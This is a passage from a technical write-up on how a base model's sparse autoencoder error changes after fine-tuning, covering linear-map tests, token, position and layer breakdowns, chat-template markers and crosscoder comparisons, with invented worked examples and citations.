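The frozen map describes how the dictionary's omissions depended on the activation before fine-tuning. If the same omissions have only grown, the frozen map should still predict them. If the target's error has a linear component in a direction the source hardly used, the refitted map should predict that component, but the frozen map should miss it.

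As an invented example, suppose activations consist of three features with orthogonal unit directions f₁, f₂ and f₃. The dictionary has a latent only for f₁. In the source, f₁ has strength 10 on 10% of tokens, f₂ has strength 2 on another random 10%, and f₃ never occurs. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, all of it along f₂, and the frozen map learns to copy the activation's f₂ component.

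If fine-tuning adds f₃ at strength 4 on 5% of tokens, the error rises by 0.05 × 4² = 0.8. The frozen map was fitted before fine-tuning added f₃, so it leaves all 0.8 unpredicted, while the refitted map copies f₃ as well and leaves no error unpredicted. If fine-tuning instead doubles the strength of f₂, the error rises from 0.4 to 1.6. The frozen map still predicts all of this larger increase, because the f₂ component of the activation doubles along with the error vector.

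The table also includes two other changes. In one, f₁ rotates by about 16 degrees towards f₃. In the other, fine-tuning adds a constant 0.9 along f₃ to every activation. The last column gives the result of a third map, which predicts the target's error from the source's activation on the same token.

| Change in the target | Mean squared error | Left by frozen map | Left by refitted map | Left by map from source activations |
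|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the source itself) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₃ appears | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.76 |
| f₂ doubles | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ rotates towards f₃ | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant shift along f₃ | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

A rotation or a constant shift produces nearly the same gap between the frozen and refitted maps as a new feature does, so the gap alone doesn't show that there is a new feature. To check for a constant shift, the researcher can keep the frozen matrix and refit only the constant vector. This refit removes the error in the last row.

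The map from source activations can predict the error caused by rotation, because the source's activation contains f₁'s strength. In this example the activation contains no information about f₃, so the map can correct only for f₃'s average and leaves 0.76 of the 0.80. The separation would be less clean in a real model, because the target computes its features from the same text that the source reads. For example, a new refusal direction might closely follow the source's representation of harmful requests, and the source's activations would then predict its strength well.

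### Why the frozen map can miss a new feature

In the example, the source never varies along f₃, so the regression cannot determine a weight for that direction, and the weight is zero only by convention. Real activations vary at least a little in every direction, and that small variation can make the test fail.

Suppose the source's activations have a variance of 0.001 along f₃ and the dictionary reconstructs none of it. The error along f₃ then equals the activation along f₃, so ordinary least squares copies that activation with a weight of 1, however small the variance. When fine-tuning makes f₃ a major feature, the frozen map predicts its error perfectly, and the test wrongly classifies the feature as an old omission that has grown.

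Overlapping features create a milder form of the problem. Other features that point partly along f₃ can give the source some variance in that direction. If the dictionary captures most but not all of that variance, the frozen map learns an intermediate weight w and leaves (1 − w)² of the new feature's squared error. With w = 0.3, it leaves 0.39 of the 0.80, so about half of the evidence is lost.

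A partial remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. If the directions are uncorrelated and the dictionary misses one of them completely, the map's weight on it is

variance / (variance + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty per token. With λ = 0.01, the weight on f₃ falls to about 0.09, and the frozen map leaves 0.66 of the 0.80. The weight on f₂, which has a variance of 0.36, stays at 0.97. The choice of λ thus sets how much a direction must vary in the source before it counts as one the source used. It seems sensible to report the result for several values, and to check how much each model's activations vary along whatever direction the refitted map finds.

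### Linear error without a new feature

Even with a well-chosen penalty, linearly predictable excess error is not enough to establish a new feature. Shifts in the average activation are common, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses them to study narrowly fine-tuned models. The researchers take the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at the middle layer, then either convert it into tokens or insert it into a prompt and read the model's next prediction. A constant shift can therefore contain information about what the model learned without being a new feature.

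Fine-tuning can also transform existing information linearly. *Task Matrices* (2025) assumes that a single matrix can map a base model's activations at some layer to the fine-tuned model's final representations on a task, and suggests that fine-tuned models work mainly by reinterpreting what the base model already represents. In an extreme case, every target activation would be a fixed matrix times the source activation plus a constant. The target would then contain no information that the source lacked, even though the dictionary might fit the target activations badly and a refitted map could predict much of the error.

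Correlated features cause another kind of mistake. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions. If a dictionary double-counts their overlap whenever both latents fire, the error tends to grow with the strength of both features. A linear map can then predict part of the error from either feature, even though the dictionary has a latent for each.

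The linear error may also contain structure that a sparse dictionary is poorly suited to represent. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesise that activations include a dense, low-dimensional component that matters to the model's computation. They add a small linear channel beside the autoencoder to absorb it. Similarly, Delisle and Tan removed the single direction with the most variance before training the dictionary and added it back afterwards, which improved the reconstruction of everything else. When they used one fewer active latent to offset the extra coefficient, 68 to 80% of the gain remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If fine-tuning strengthens a dense component like this, the linear error could grow without any new sparse feature.

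A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggested that the linear part might also hold weak features that take up several dimensions. A dictionary would use several latents on such features for little reduction in error. The post's experiments on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B found that the error affects the model's answers, but they didn't separate the error's linear and nonlinear parts.

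### Overfitting and changes in frequency

The regression has enough weights to fit noise. For Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, b* has nearly 17 million. Even if the error were unrelated to the activation, a map fitted by least squares to 150,000 independent tokens would appear to explain about 2.7% of the error's variance on those tokens. With 10,000 tokens, it would appear to explain 41%, and its predictions on new tokens would be about 70% worse than using no map. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so the real risk of overfitting is greater than in these examples.

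Chat data for a particular target may be scarce, so overfitting is a concern. Testing on separate documents exposes it, and a ridge penalty reduces it. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used ridge regression on 500,000 tokens to fit similar maps, but those maps predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. Even in a sample of that size, a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would appear only about 50 times.

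The refitted map will usually do slightly better than the frozen one even without overfitting or a new feature, because the best weights depend on how common each feature is. In the earlier table, a missing feature gets a weight of 0.80 if it occurs on 1% of tokens and 0.95 if it occurs on 5%. If fine-tuning raises an old feature's frequency from 1% to 5%, the frozen map leaves an error of about 0.056 and the refitted map leaves 0.038. This gap of 0.018 is small compared with the 0.8 from the new feature in the worked example, but many such gaps could add up. Running the same test on a null fine-tune measures the gap that appears without the target's particular training.

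### New features outside the linear error

A new feature doesn't have to be linearly predictable either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if some linear decoder can recover it almost completely, and in nonlinear superposition if recovery takes a nonlinear decoder. A new feature in nonlinear superposition still has a direction, and later layers can still use it because they contain nonlinear steps.

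*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* argues that features no linear readout can separate are also hard for a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder to detect, because the encoder makes only one linear pass before its threshold. The researchers therefore propose an encoder that refines its choice of latents over several steps. The frozen and refitted maps have the same weakness, and they also lack the encoder's threshold. A rare feature, or one that overlaps heavily with common features, could raise the target's error while both maps leave almost all of the increase unexplained.

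This matters for fine-tuned models because behaviour learned in fine-tuning may be rare in the test text. A feature for a secret trigger phrase, for example, might fire on one token in 10,000, and in the earlier calculation only 4% of such a feature's variance became linear error. Using text in which the behaviour is common would help, since 95% of the variance becomes linear error when the feature fires on 5% of tokens.

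### When only the nonlinear error rises

If the target has more nonlinear error than the source on the same tokens but about the same linear error, a rare new feature could be the cause, but any of several changes to old features could produce the same pattern.

Thresholds are probably the most common of these. For example, a dictionary whose JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2 makes no error on a feature whose strength in the source is always 0 or 2.5. If the feature's strength in the target is 0, 1.9 or 2.5 equally often, the errors are 0, 1.9 and 0. The error rises and then falls as the feature gets stronger, so the best straight line explains only 8% of its variance. In Chopra's experiments, the latents changed far more than the activations did at every dictionary width, so fine-tuning may well push many latents across their thresholds.

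Curved features can also raise the nonlinear error, but only if the dictionary already has latents for them. If the dictionary misses a circular feature entirely, the error is linear, because the feature lies in a plane and a linear map can copy both of its dimensions. If eight latents cover the circle and one fires at a time, about 5% of the feature's variance is left as error, and about 95% of that error is nonlinear. A target that uses an old circular feature more often would therefore show more nonlinear error, even though the feature itself has not changed.

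Another check is whether the nonlinear error depends on the reconstruction in the same way in both models. In the source model that Engels and colleagues studied, a linear map from the reconstruction, Sae(x), explained about half the variance of the nonlinear error. They caution that part of this relationship is built in, because the error is calculated by subtracting the reconstruction. The relationship can still serve as a baseline, though this use is untested. If such a map, fitted on the source model and then frozen, also predicts the increase in the target's nonlinear error, the increase is more likely to come from old latents producing their usual errors more often.

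The slower search for a better sparse code left the source model's nonlinear error almost unchanged, so if it removes much of the target's excess nonlinear error, fine-tuning has probably disrupted how the encoder selects latents. Any excess that remains after the search could come from a rare feature, curved structure, or latents whose directions no longer quite fit.

The error also contains information about the fine-tuning data that the reconstruction lacks. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* trained detectors to tell whether a Pythia model had seen a given document during fine-tuning. The detectors did worse on the dictionary's reconstruction but recovered much of the lost signal from the error. Memorising a document could change the strengths of old features without adding a direction, so this isn't evidence of new features. Running such detectors separately on the linear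 and nonlinear parts of the error would show which holds the signal.

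## Locating excess error by token position and layer

Fine-tuning may raise a dictionary's error slightly on every token or enormously on the first token of each passage. The average can be the same in both cases, but the causes are likely to differ. A slight rise everywhere would fit a shift in the average activation or a general change in scale. A feature for refusing requests should raise the error mostly on harmful requests. Breaking the excess error down by token and layer narrows the possible causes before anyone looks for a new direction.

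### Paired differences for each token

With both models reading identical text, each token has a paired difference in squared error:

d = ‖e_T‖² − ‖e_S‖²

The average of d is the average excess. To see how unevenly the excess falls, sort the tokens by d and calculate

top-1% share = (sum of d over the 1% of tokens with the largest d) / (sum of d over all tokens)

The table shows three invented targets, each tested on 10,000 tokens. Mean squared error rises from 30 to 35 in all three, so each has a total excess of 50,000.

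| Target | Change on each of the top 100 tokens | Change on each of the other 9,900 | Top-1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +5 | 1% |
| B | +410 | +0.9 | 82% |
| C | +1,000 | −5.1 | 200% |

Target C's share is above 100% because the dictionary fits most of its tokens slightly better after fine-tuning, and those gains are subtracted from the total. Reporting the increases and decreases in error separately (100,000 and 50,000 here) is clearer than reporting the share alone.

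A high share can have ordinary causes. Some tokens are hard for any dictionary to reconstruct. If the hardest 1% account for 6% of the error on the source model, lengthening every error vector by the same percentage would also give them 6% of the excess. Chance also produces high shares. If d followed a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 50, the top 1% of tokens would average about 138 and account for 28% of the excess, even with no difference between types of token. The same share calculated for a null fine-tune is a more realistic baseline than either of these figures.

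Rerunning the same text can't confirm the list of top tokens, because the models will produce the same numbers again. The list has to become a rule about kinds of tokens, such as "newlines in the first ten positions", which a researcher can then test on new documents. Position in the passage, token type and role in the conversation are the obvious ways to group tokens. The average excess is the sum over groups of

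(group's share of all tokens) × (average d in the group)

Here is an invented breakdown of chat text on which mean squared error again rises from 30 to 35:

| Group | Share of tokens | Error, source to target | Contribution to the average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-template markers | 4% | 30 to 105 | 3.0 |
| User's text | 40% | 30 to 31 | 0.4 |
| First ten tokens of each response | 6% | 30 to 40 | 0.6 |
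| Rest of the response | 50% | 30 to 32 | 1.0 |

The markers make up 4% of the tokens but account for 60% of the excess error. Excluding them lowers the average excess from 5 to about 2.1.

Comparing squared errors works better here than computing an FVU for each group. A marker that always opens the conversation has nearly the same activation every time, so the variance within its group is close to zero and even a small error gives a very large FVU. Dividing every group's error by the variance of the whole dataset avoids this.

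The groups also overlap. The beginning-of-sequence marker is always at position 1, and in short conversations the template markers are all near the start. A researcher who finds excess error on newlines should check whether it also occurs on newlines in the middle of a passage, and on other tokens near the beginning.

Choosing the groups on half of the documents and measuring them on the other half guards against chance findings. The largest rise in error among 50 token types will probably shrink on new text. If most of it remains, it is probably real. The frozen and refitted linear maps can then show whether the excess in that group is linear, though they should be fitted on all tokens because a small group provides too little data. Engels and colleagues found that the split into linear and nonlinear error makes sense at the token level. On a sample of 100 tokens from the Pile, wider dictionaries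 reduced the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part on each token stayed about the same.

### Tokens with unusually long activations

Excess error is best documented on tokens whose activation norms are several times the average. The 2024 experiment that moved dictionaries between Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version also covered Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first Gemma 2B. To find the tokens where the transfer failed, the researchers set a norm threshold for each model family and listed every token above it in a sample of 100,000 tokens from the Pile.

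| Model | Threshold, as a multiple of the average length | Share of tokens above it | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1.6 | 0.05% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat | 1.6 | 0.17% | 29% beginning-of-sequence, 71% others in the first ten positions |
| Gemma 2B | 6.6 | 0.19% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 6.6 | 0.19% | All beginning-of-sequence |
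| Mistral-7B | 3.1 | 0.19% | 63% beginning-of-sequence, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 3.1 | 0.22% | 53% beginning-of-sequence, 46% newlines |

Dictionaries trained on one model of a pair reconstructed these tokens very badly in the other. The tokens make up well under 1% of the text, but they inflated the average error and L0 so much that the researchers left them out of most of their results.

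The table also shows that the outliers can change after fine-tuning. Its percentages work out to about 49 outliers in 100,000 tokens for base Qwen, all beginning-of-sequence markers. The chat version had about as many outlying markers, plus about 120 other outliers near the start of a passage. In Mistral, the number of outlying newlines rose from 49 to 101. Filtering each model's activations by length separately will therefore remove different tokens from the two models and break the pairing. It is safer to remove a token from both models if it is an outlier in either, and to report the error on the removed tokens separately.

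Outliers of this kind are weak evidence of a new feature, because most of them were already outliers in the source model. A change in the length or direction of an old pattern is a more likely explanation. The failure also took little training to repair. The researchers trained the Mistral source dictionary for 5 million more tokens on the target's activations, and it then matched a target-trained dictionary that had used 800 million tokens, with the outliers included. This doesn't rule out a new feature, since further training can also give a new feature its own latent. The 120 extra outliers in Qwen's chat model are stronger evidence of new features, but nobody seems to have checked what they do.

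### Early positions in a passage

Ordinary tokens near the start of a passage are unusually easy to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the error of dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B against position, leaving out special tokens. The error was close to zero on the first few tokens, rose quickly, then more slowly, and then levelled off. This is probably because a token with little text before it has less context to represent, so fewer features are present at once.

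A large relative change at these positions barely changes the average. A rise from 2 to 4 at position 3 doubles the error there but adds less to the average than a rise from 30 to 33 at a later position. Plotting both the difference and the ratio at each position shows both absolute and relative changes.

Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 token positions when they studied ordinary error, which makes sense when position effects would only interfere with the analysis. In a fine-tuned model, however, those positions may contain evidence of the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared base and fine-tuned activations on the first few tokens of 10,000 samples of pretraining text, averaging separately at each position. These averages contained information about the subject of the fine-tuning, although the text was unrelated to it.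 An offset like this can differ between positions, and averaging over a long passage could dilute one that exists only at the start, so it is worth averaging the error vectors at each early position as well as over whole passages.

Position within the response matters too. Minder and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence was more than three times as large over the second to tenth tokens of each response as over the full response. Those nine tokens make up less than 2% of a 500-token response, so a feature that shapes how a response begins could greatly affect the model's behaviour and contribute almost nothing to the average error.

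### Chat-template markers

New features may be concentrated at the template markers. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that learns from both models at once, and found that 40% of the latents it assigned only to the chat model fire mainly on template markers. They then ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's layer-13 activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at the markers. This restored the chat model's normal predictions at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents they had selected. Adding those latents closed about half of the gap near the start of the response.

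A source dictionary is also least reliable on template markers. If it was trained on web text, its training data probably contained few or none of them, and Lieberum and colleagues also excluded beginning- and end-of-sequence tokens when training Gemma Scope. A large error on a marker in the target model could therefore mean that fine-tuning added something new at that position, or just that the dictionary can't reconstruct that token in any model.

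Running the source (base) model on the same template helps to separate error caused by unfamiliar tokens from error caused by fine-tuning. Suppose the target (chat) model's squared error on the markers is 95. If the source's error on them is 90, unfamiliar tokens explain nearly all of the target's error. If the source's error is 20, fine-tuning has changed something, but not necessarily by adding a new feature. The source had little training pressure to use the markers, so its activations there may be simple and easy to reconstruct, and almost any use the target makes of them would raise the error. If the source's error is 150, the excess is negative, and a general improvement in reconstruction could hide the error from a new feature.

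Another check (not from any paper) is to replace the markers with plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", which are common in the text a base model is trained on. If the excess error on the rest of the conversation stays about the same, unfamiliar markers aren't causing it. A fall in the excess would be harder to interpret, because the chat model may behave differently without its usual template.

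Markers before and after the user's message should be analyzed separately. These models read from left to right, so the markers that open a conversation have the same activations whatever the user writes. A thousand conversations provide only one observation of each opening marker, and its error can't depend on the request. The markers between the message and the response come after the request and can contain information about it. Minder and colleagues cite research in which chat models gather information at template tokens and rely on it to refuse requests. Excess error on these later markers is more interesting, especially if it differs between harmful and harmless requests.

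A target-trained dictionary may not show how low the error on opening markers can go, because its training may have excluded them. To train dictionaries for instruction-tuned Gemma, Lieberum and colleagues put the model's user prefix before each web document and its response prefix after it. They excluded the user prefix from training because its activations have much larger norms than the others and are identical in every document. They did train on the response prefix, so their dictionaries are a better guide to how low the error can go there.

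The template also moves each word of the conversation several positions later, where ordinary error is higher, so a comparison with and without the template should match tokens by word rather than by position. Template tokens may also distort rankings of latents. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) looked for base-dictionary latents that were more important in Gemma 2 2B's chat version and found nothing interpretable. They list interference from template tokens as one possible reason, along with an undertrained dictionary and too large a difference between the models.

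### How changes build up across layers

It is tempting to compute the excess at every layer and conclude that fine-tuning acted where the excess is largest. But the residual stream is a running sum, so the excess at one layer may come from an earlier one. If x is the activation entering a layer and f(x) is what the layer adds, the activation leaving it is x + f(x). The difference between the two models after several layers is then

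x_T − x_S = (difference in token embeddings) + sum over earlier layers of [f_T(x_T) − f_S(x_S)]

Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 5, which now adds a vector that the dictionaries can't express. Unless a later layer removes it, the vector is still in the residual stream at layer 20, and every dictionary from layer 5 onwards shows excess error. Later layers can also respond to the changed input and add further differences, even though their weights haven't changed.

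The excess can also shrink with depth. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) points out that some parts of a model delete information from the stream, so fine-tuning can change the middle layers considerably with little effect on the next-token prediction. FVU can also fall without any deletion if the total variance grows with depth. For example, if the vector from layer 5 has an average squared length of 1, it adds 10 percentage points to FVU where the total variance is 10, but only 1 point at a later layer where the variance is 100. The first layer at which the excess clearly exceeds that of a null fine-tune is therefore more informative than the layer with the largest excess.

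Each layer has its own dictionary and its own level of ordinary error, so layers are comparable only if their dictionaries have the same width and L0.

Dictionaries for the individual parts of a layer reduce the problem. Gemma Scope has separate dictionaries for the attention heads, which move information between tokens, for the feed-forward block that follows, and for the residual stream. The attention and feed-forward dictionaries reconstruct only what their own layer produces, so a vector carried forward from layer 5 doesn't appear directly in their input at layer 20, though it can still change what layer 20 produces.

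A researcher can also compare how the error vector changes at different layers. If the change at layer 20 points in much the same direction as the change at layer 10, layer 20 has probably inherited it. This comparison is untested on fine-tuned models, and results on ordinary error offer little guidance on what to expect. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from dictionary reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and feed-forward outputs that feed into layer 20. Each reconstruction predicted only 6 to 10% of the error. The earlier errors might have predicted more, but they were not used as predictors.

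### Running one target layer on source activations

A more direct test is to run a single layer from the target on the source's activations, which removes the effect of all changes in earlier layers. The version below, which measures the result with a dictionary, is not a published method.

1. Run the source model on a passage and save the activations x_S that enter the chosen layer, at every position. Attention uses the earlier tokens, so it isn't enough to save one position.
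2. Run the source's layer on them to get y_S = x_S + f_S(x_S).
3. Run the target's layer on the same activations to get a hybrid, h = x_S + f_T(x_S).
4. Run the whole target model on the passage to get its real output at this layer, y_T.
5. Apply the source dictionary for this layer's output to all three.

If E is the squared reconstruction error, the excess splits into two parts:

own contribution = E(h) − E(y_S)

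inherited excess = E(y_T) − E(h)

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the first two coordinates exactly and has no latent for the third. In the source, the activation entering the layer is (4, 1, 0) and the layer adds (1, 0, 0), giving (5, 1, 0) with no error. In the target, earlier layers have already added 2 to the third coordinate, and this layer adds (1, 0, 1). The target's output is therefore (5, 1, 3), with a squared error of 9. The hybrid adds the target layer's update to the source activation, giving (5, 1, 1), so the layer's own contribution to the squared error is 1 and the other 8 is inherited.

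Reversing the order gives a different split. Running the source's layer on the target's activations produces (5, 1, 2), with a squared error of 4, so the inherited part is 4 and the layer's own contribution is 5. The splits differ because the earlier change and this layer's change point in the same direction, and squaring their sum creates a cross term of 4 that could be assigned to either change. Reporting both splits shows how much the result depends on the order.

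*TuCo* comes closest to this test in the published literature. At each layer, Nuti and colleagues run both the pretrained and the fine-tuned layer on the same input and take the difference as the contribution of fine-tuning. Their input comes from the fine-tuned model, so the method corresponds to the reversed order, and they use no dictionary. They add up the contributions over all layers at the last token of the prompt and compare the length of that sum with the length of the pretrained layers' sum:

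TuCo = ‖fine-tuning sum‖ / (‖pretraining sum‖ + ‖fine-tuning sum‖)

The value was much lower on web text than on chat text, as one would hope for a measure of chat tuning. The layer differences also affect behaviour, since making them 25% larger in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. These results support separating a layer's own change from its inputs, but they don't show whether a source dictionary could reconstruct that change.

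Hybrids can mislead when several layers have changed together. Suppose the source's early layers write a signal of strength 3 in a direction the dictionary lacks, while in the target the chosen layer writes it instead. Both models then have the same activation and a squared error of 9. The hybrid contains the signal twice, at a total strength of 6, so its squared error is 36. The test gives the layer an own contribution of 27 and an inherited excess of −27, although the total excess is zero. Large values that cancel like this suggest that the split means little. Hybrids are also less reliable when the two models' activations are far apart, as in the first Gemma 2B.

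Dumas and colleagues mixed layers on a larger scale, progressively replacing the layers of Gemma 2 2B's base version with those of its chat version. The model began to follow instructions once half of the layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained it, the model named OpenAI at the early stages and correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25 of 26. Different parts of the chat model's behaviour therefore seem to depend on layers at different depths. The experiment tested only behaviour, but running the source dictionaries on such a series of mixed models would show at which replacement the excess error appears.

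### Latent changes at three depths of Gemma 3 1B

The most detailed measurements of how a dictionary's latents change at different depths come from Chopra, who fine-tuned all the weights of four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. The tasks were logical inference (MultiNLI), tool calling, school mathematics (GSM8K) and harmful requests (WildJailbreak), with 2,000 examples each. Chopra then ran each copy on held-out examples of its own task. The table gives the average cosine similarities with the original model at the end of training, for dictionaries with 262,000 latents.

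| Task | Layer 7: activations, latents | Layer 13: activations, latents | Layer 22: activations, latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

Both similarities are lowest at layer 22 for every task, which is consistent with changes that build up with depth. But for mathematics and tool calling, latent similarity is slightly higher at layer 13 than at layer 7. Much of the change comes early in training. After 400 examples of logical inference, latent similarity at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740.

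The paper doesn't report reconstruction error, and these figures can't replace it, because latents can change completely while the dictionary fits just as well. Suppose a dictionary has two latents with almost the same direction, (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14), and fine-tuning turns an activation from the first direction to the second. One latent switches off and the other switches on, so latent similarity is 0, but the dictionary reconstructs both activations almost exactly. Error can also rise while the latents stay the same. If the activation changes from (4, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 3) and nothing in the dictionary responds to the third coordinate, latent similarity is 1 while the squared error rises from 0 to 9. Chopra's latent measurements wouldn't detect a new feature of this kind.

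The cosine similarity between the source and target activations limits how large a new component at right angles to the source activation can be. With an average cosine of 0.960, that component holds, on average, at most 1 − 0.960² ≈ 8% of the target activation's squared length. At layer 7, where the cosine is 0.996, the limit is 0.8%. But 8% of the squared length may be a large share of the variance. If the mean activation accounts for 80% of the squared length, only 20% is variance, and 8% of the total equals up to 40% of that variance. The excess error could be larger still, because latents that cross their thresholds can add error well beyond the change in the activation.

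Chopra also found the main directions in the difference between the two models' activations. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 79% of the variance of the difference for the logic, mathematics and tool-calling models. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33%. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning makes broad, simple shifts in early layers and more varied changes in deep ones. This may be right, but a few tokens with very large activations could produce the same pattern at layer 7, because the calculation gives large differences more weight. Repeating the calculation without the outlier tokens would be an easy check.

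The paper's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has less support. It rests on a count of 30 changed latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the model trained on harmful requests. Chopra collected ten latents for each direction of change flagged as unusual, so the count reflects three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents changed overall. The latent similarities suggest a larger change at layer 22, where they fell to 0.707, than at layer 7, where they fell to 0.898.

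### Layer-by-layer error in fine-tuned text detectors

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) does report reconstruction error, comparing it layer by layer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to recognise AI-written text, replacing the part that predicts the next token with a two-way classifier. They made one detector for general text, one for peer reviews written by GPT-4o and one for peer reviews written by Llama 3.1. The table gives each dictionary's FVU, with L0 in brackets.

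| Model and text | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, general text | 11.3% (49) | 15.5% (68) | 13.5% (67) | 13.8% (74) |
| Detector, general text | 3.7% (40) | 3.4% (24) | 3.8% (16) | 5.2% (7) |
| Base model, peer reviews | 7.2% (32) | 10.5% (46) | 8.5% (45) | 8.6% (45) |
| GPT-4o detector, peer reviews | 2.5% (13) | 3.0% (7) | 2.7% (6) | 3.5% (5) |
| Llama detector, peer reviews | 1.5% (16) | 1.4% (9) | 1.5% (7) | 2.2% (5) |

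The researchers started with Gemma Scope dictionaries, trained each one further on the activations of a single model, and tested it on that same model. The detector rows therefore show how low the error can go on the target. They don't measure how badly an unchanged base dictionary would do there, so they aren't evidence that base dictionaries transfer well or even improve.

A fall in ordinary error can hide excess error, and these figures suggest how much it could hide at each layer. Suppose the unchanged base dictionary left 13.8% of the variance unexplained on the general detector at layer 22. Subtracting the base model's 13.8% would give an excess of zero. But the detector's own dictionary leaves only 5.2% unexplained, with about a tenth as many active latents, so the subtraction would miss 8.6 points of avoidable error.

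In the detectors, L0 falls steadily with depth, from 40 to 7 on general text, while in the base model it is higher at the deeper layers than at layer 7. The researchers suggest that fine-tuned models may process information fundamentally differently. A simpler possibility is that a detector only has to produce one yes-or-no answer at the end, so its deeper layers can discard most of the information needed to predict the next word. It is also possible that the answer takes up a single direction with very large variance, which a dictionary can reconstruct with a few latents. Such a direction would make the FVU misleadingly low, as massive activations do.

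## Testing whether the excess contains a new feature

Suppose the target has excess error that a null fine-tune doesn't reproduce and that a slower search for sparse codes leaves in place. To show that this error contains a new feature, a researcher has to find a specific direction and check that the target uses it, the source doesn't, and the dictionary can't express it. One way to do this (not taken from any paper) has four steps:

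1. Use half of the documents to find a candidate. For example, train a small dictionary on the target's errors, as Engels and colleagues did with a source model's errors. Each latent then provides a direction v and a strength g on every token.
2. Freeze v and the rule for computing g, and run them on the other half. The candidate should fire on the same kind of text and explain about as much of the error as before.
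3. Run the source on this held-out text and look for v in both its activations and its errors, in case the dictionary has always missed it.
4. Remove v from the target and record what happens to its behaviour, then do the same with random directions of the same length.

A candidate should also recur when the small dictionary is retrained with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this by training several dictionaries on the same data and counting how many contain a match for a given latent, meaning a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. If 8 of 10 other dictionaries contain a match, the latent's estimated chance of reappearing is 0.8. A candidate that rarely reappears may still be part of a real structure, since two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions.

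Repeating the dictionary training doesn't test whether the feature depends on one fine-tuning run. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 146 latents passed a corrected significance test, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five training runs. They know of no mechanistic study of reinforcement learning that compares its reported changes with the variation between repeated runs.

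### How a crosscoder compares two models

The most developed tests for step 3 come from work on crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models. In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

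A crosscoder's encoder reads both models' activations on the same token. Latent j has a single strength,

f_j = ReLU(a_j · x_S + c_j · x_T + b_j)

where a_j and c_j are lists of encoder weights and b_j is a constant. The decoder has two directions for each latent, p_j for the source and q_j for the target, and reconstructs the activations separately:

reconstruction of x_S = sum of f_j p_j + a constant vector

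reconstruction of x_T = sum of f_j q_j + another constant vector

If only the target has a concept, p_j is of no use in reconstructing the source, and training should shrink it to zero. The relative length of the two directions is therefore a natural measure of which model has the concept:

Δ_j = ½ × [(‖q_j‖ − ‖p_j‖) / max(‖q_j‖, ‖p_j‖) + 1]

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, 1 means only the target's direction is left, and 0 means only the source's is left. The researchers called a latent "chat-only" if its value was at least 0.9. Their first crosscoder, which used an L1 penalty, had 3,176 such latents.

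Most of the latents that looked chat-only turned out not to be specific to the chat model. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two lengths, which can erase a direction that the source uses. As an invented example, suppose a concept has strength 2 in the source and 5 in the target, and the penalty lowers each contribution by 2. The target's contribution falls to 3 and the source's to 0. The latent now looks chat-only, although the source has the concept at 40% of the target's strength. The source's entire use of the concept is left in its error. The researchers call this "complete shrinkage".

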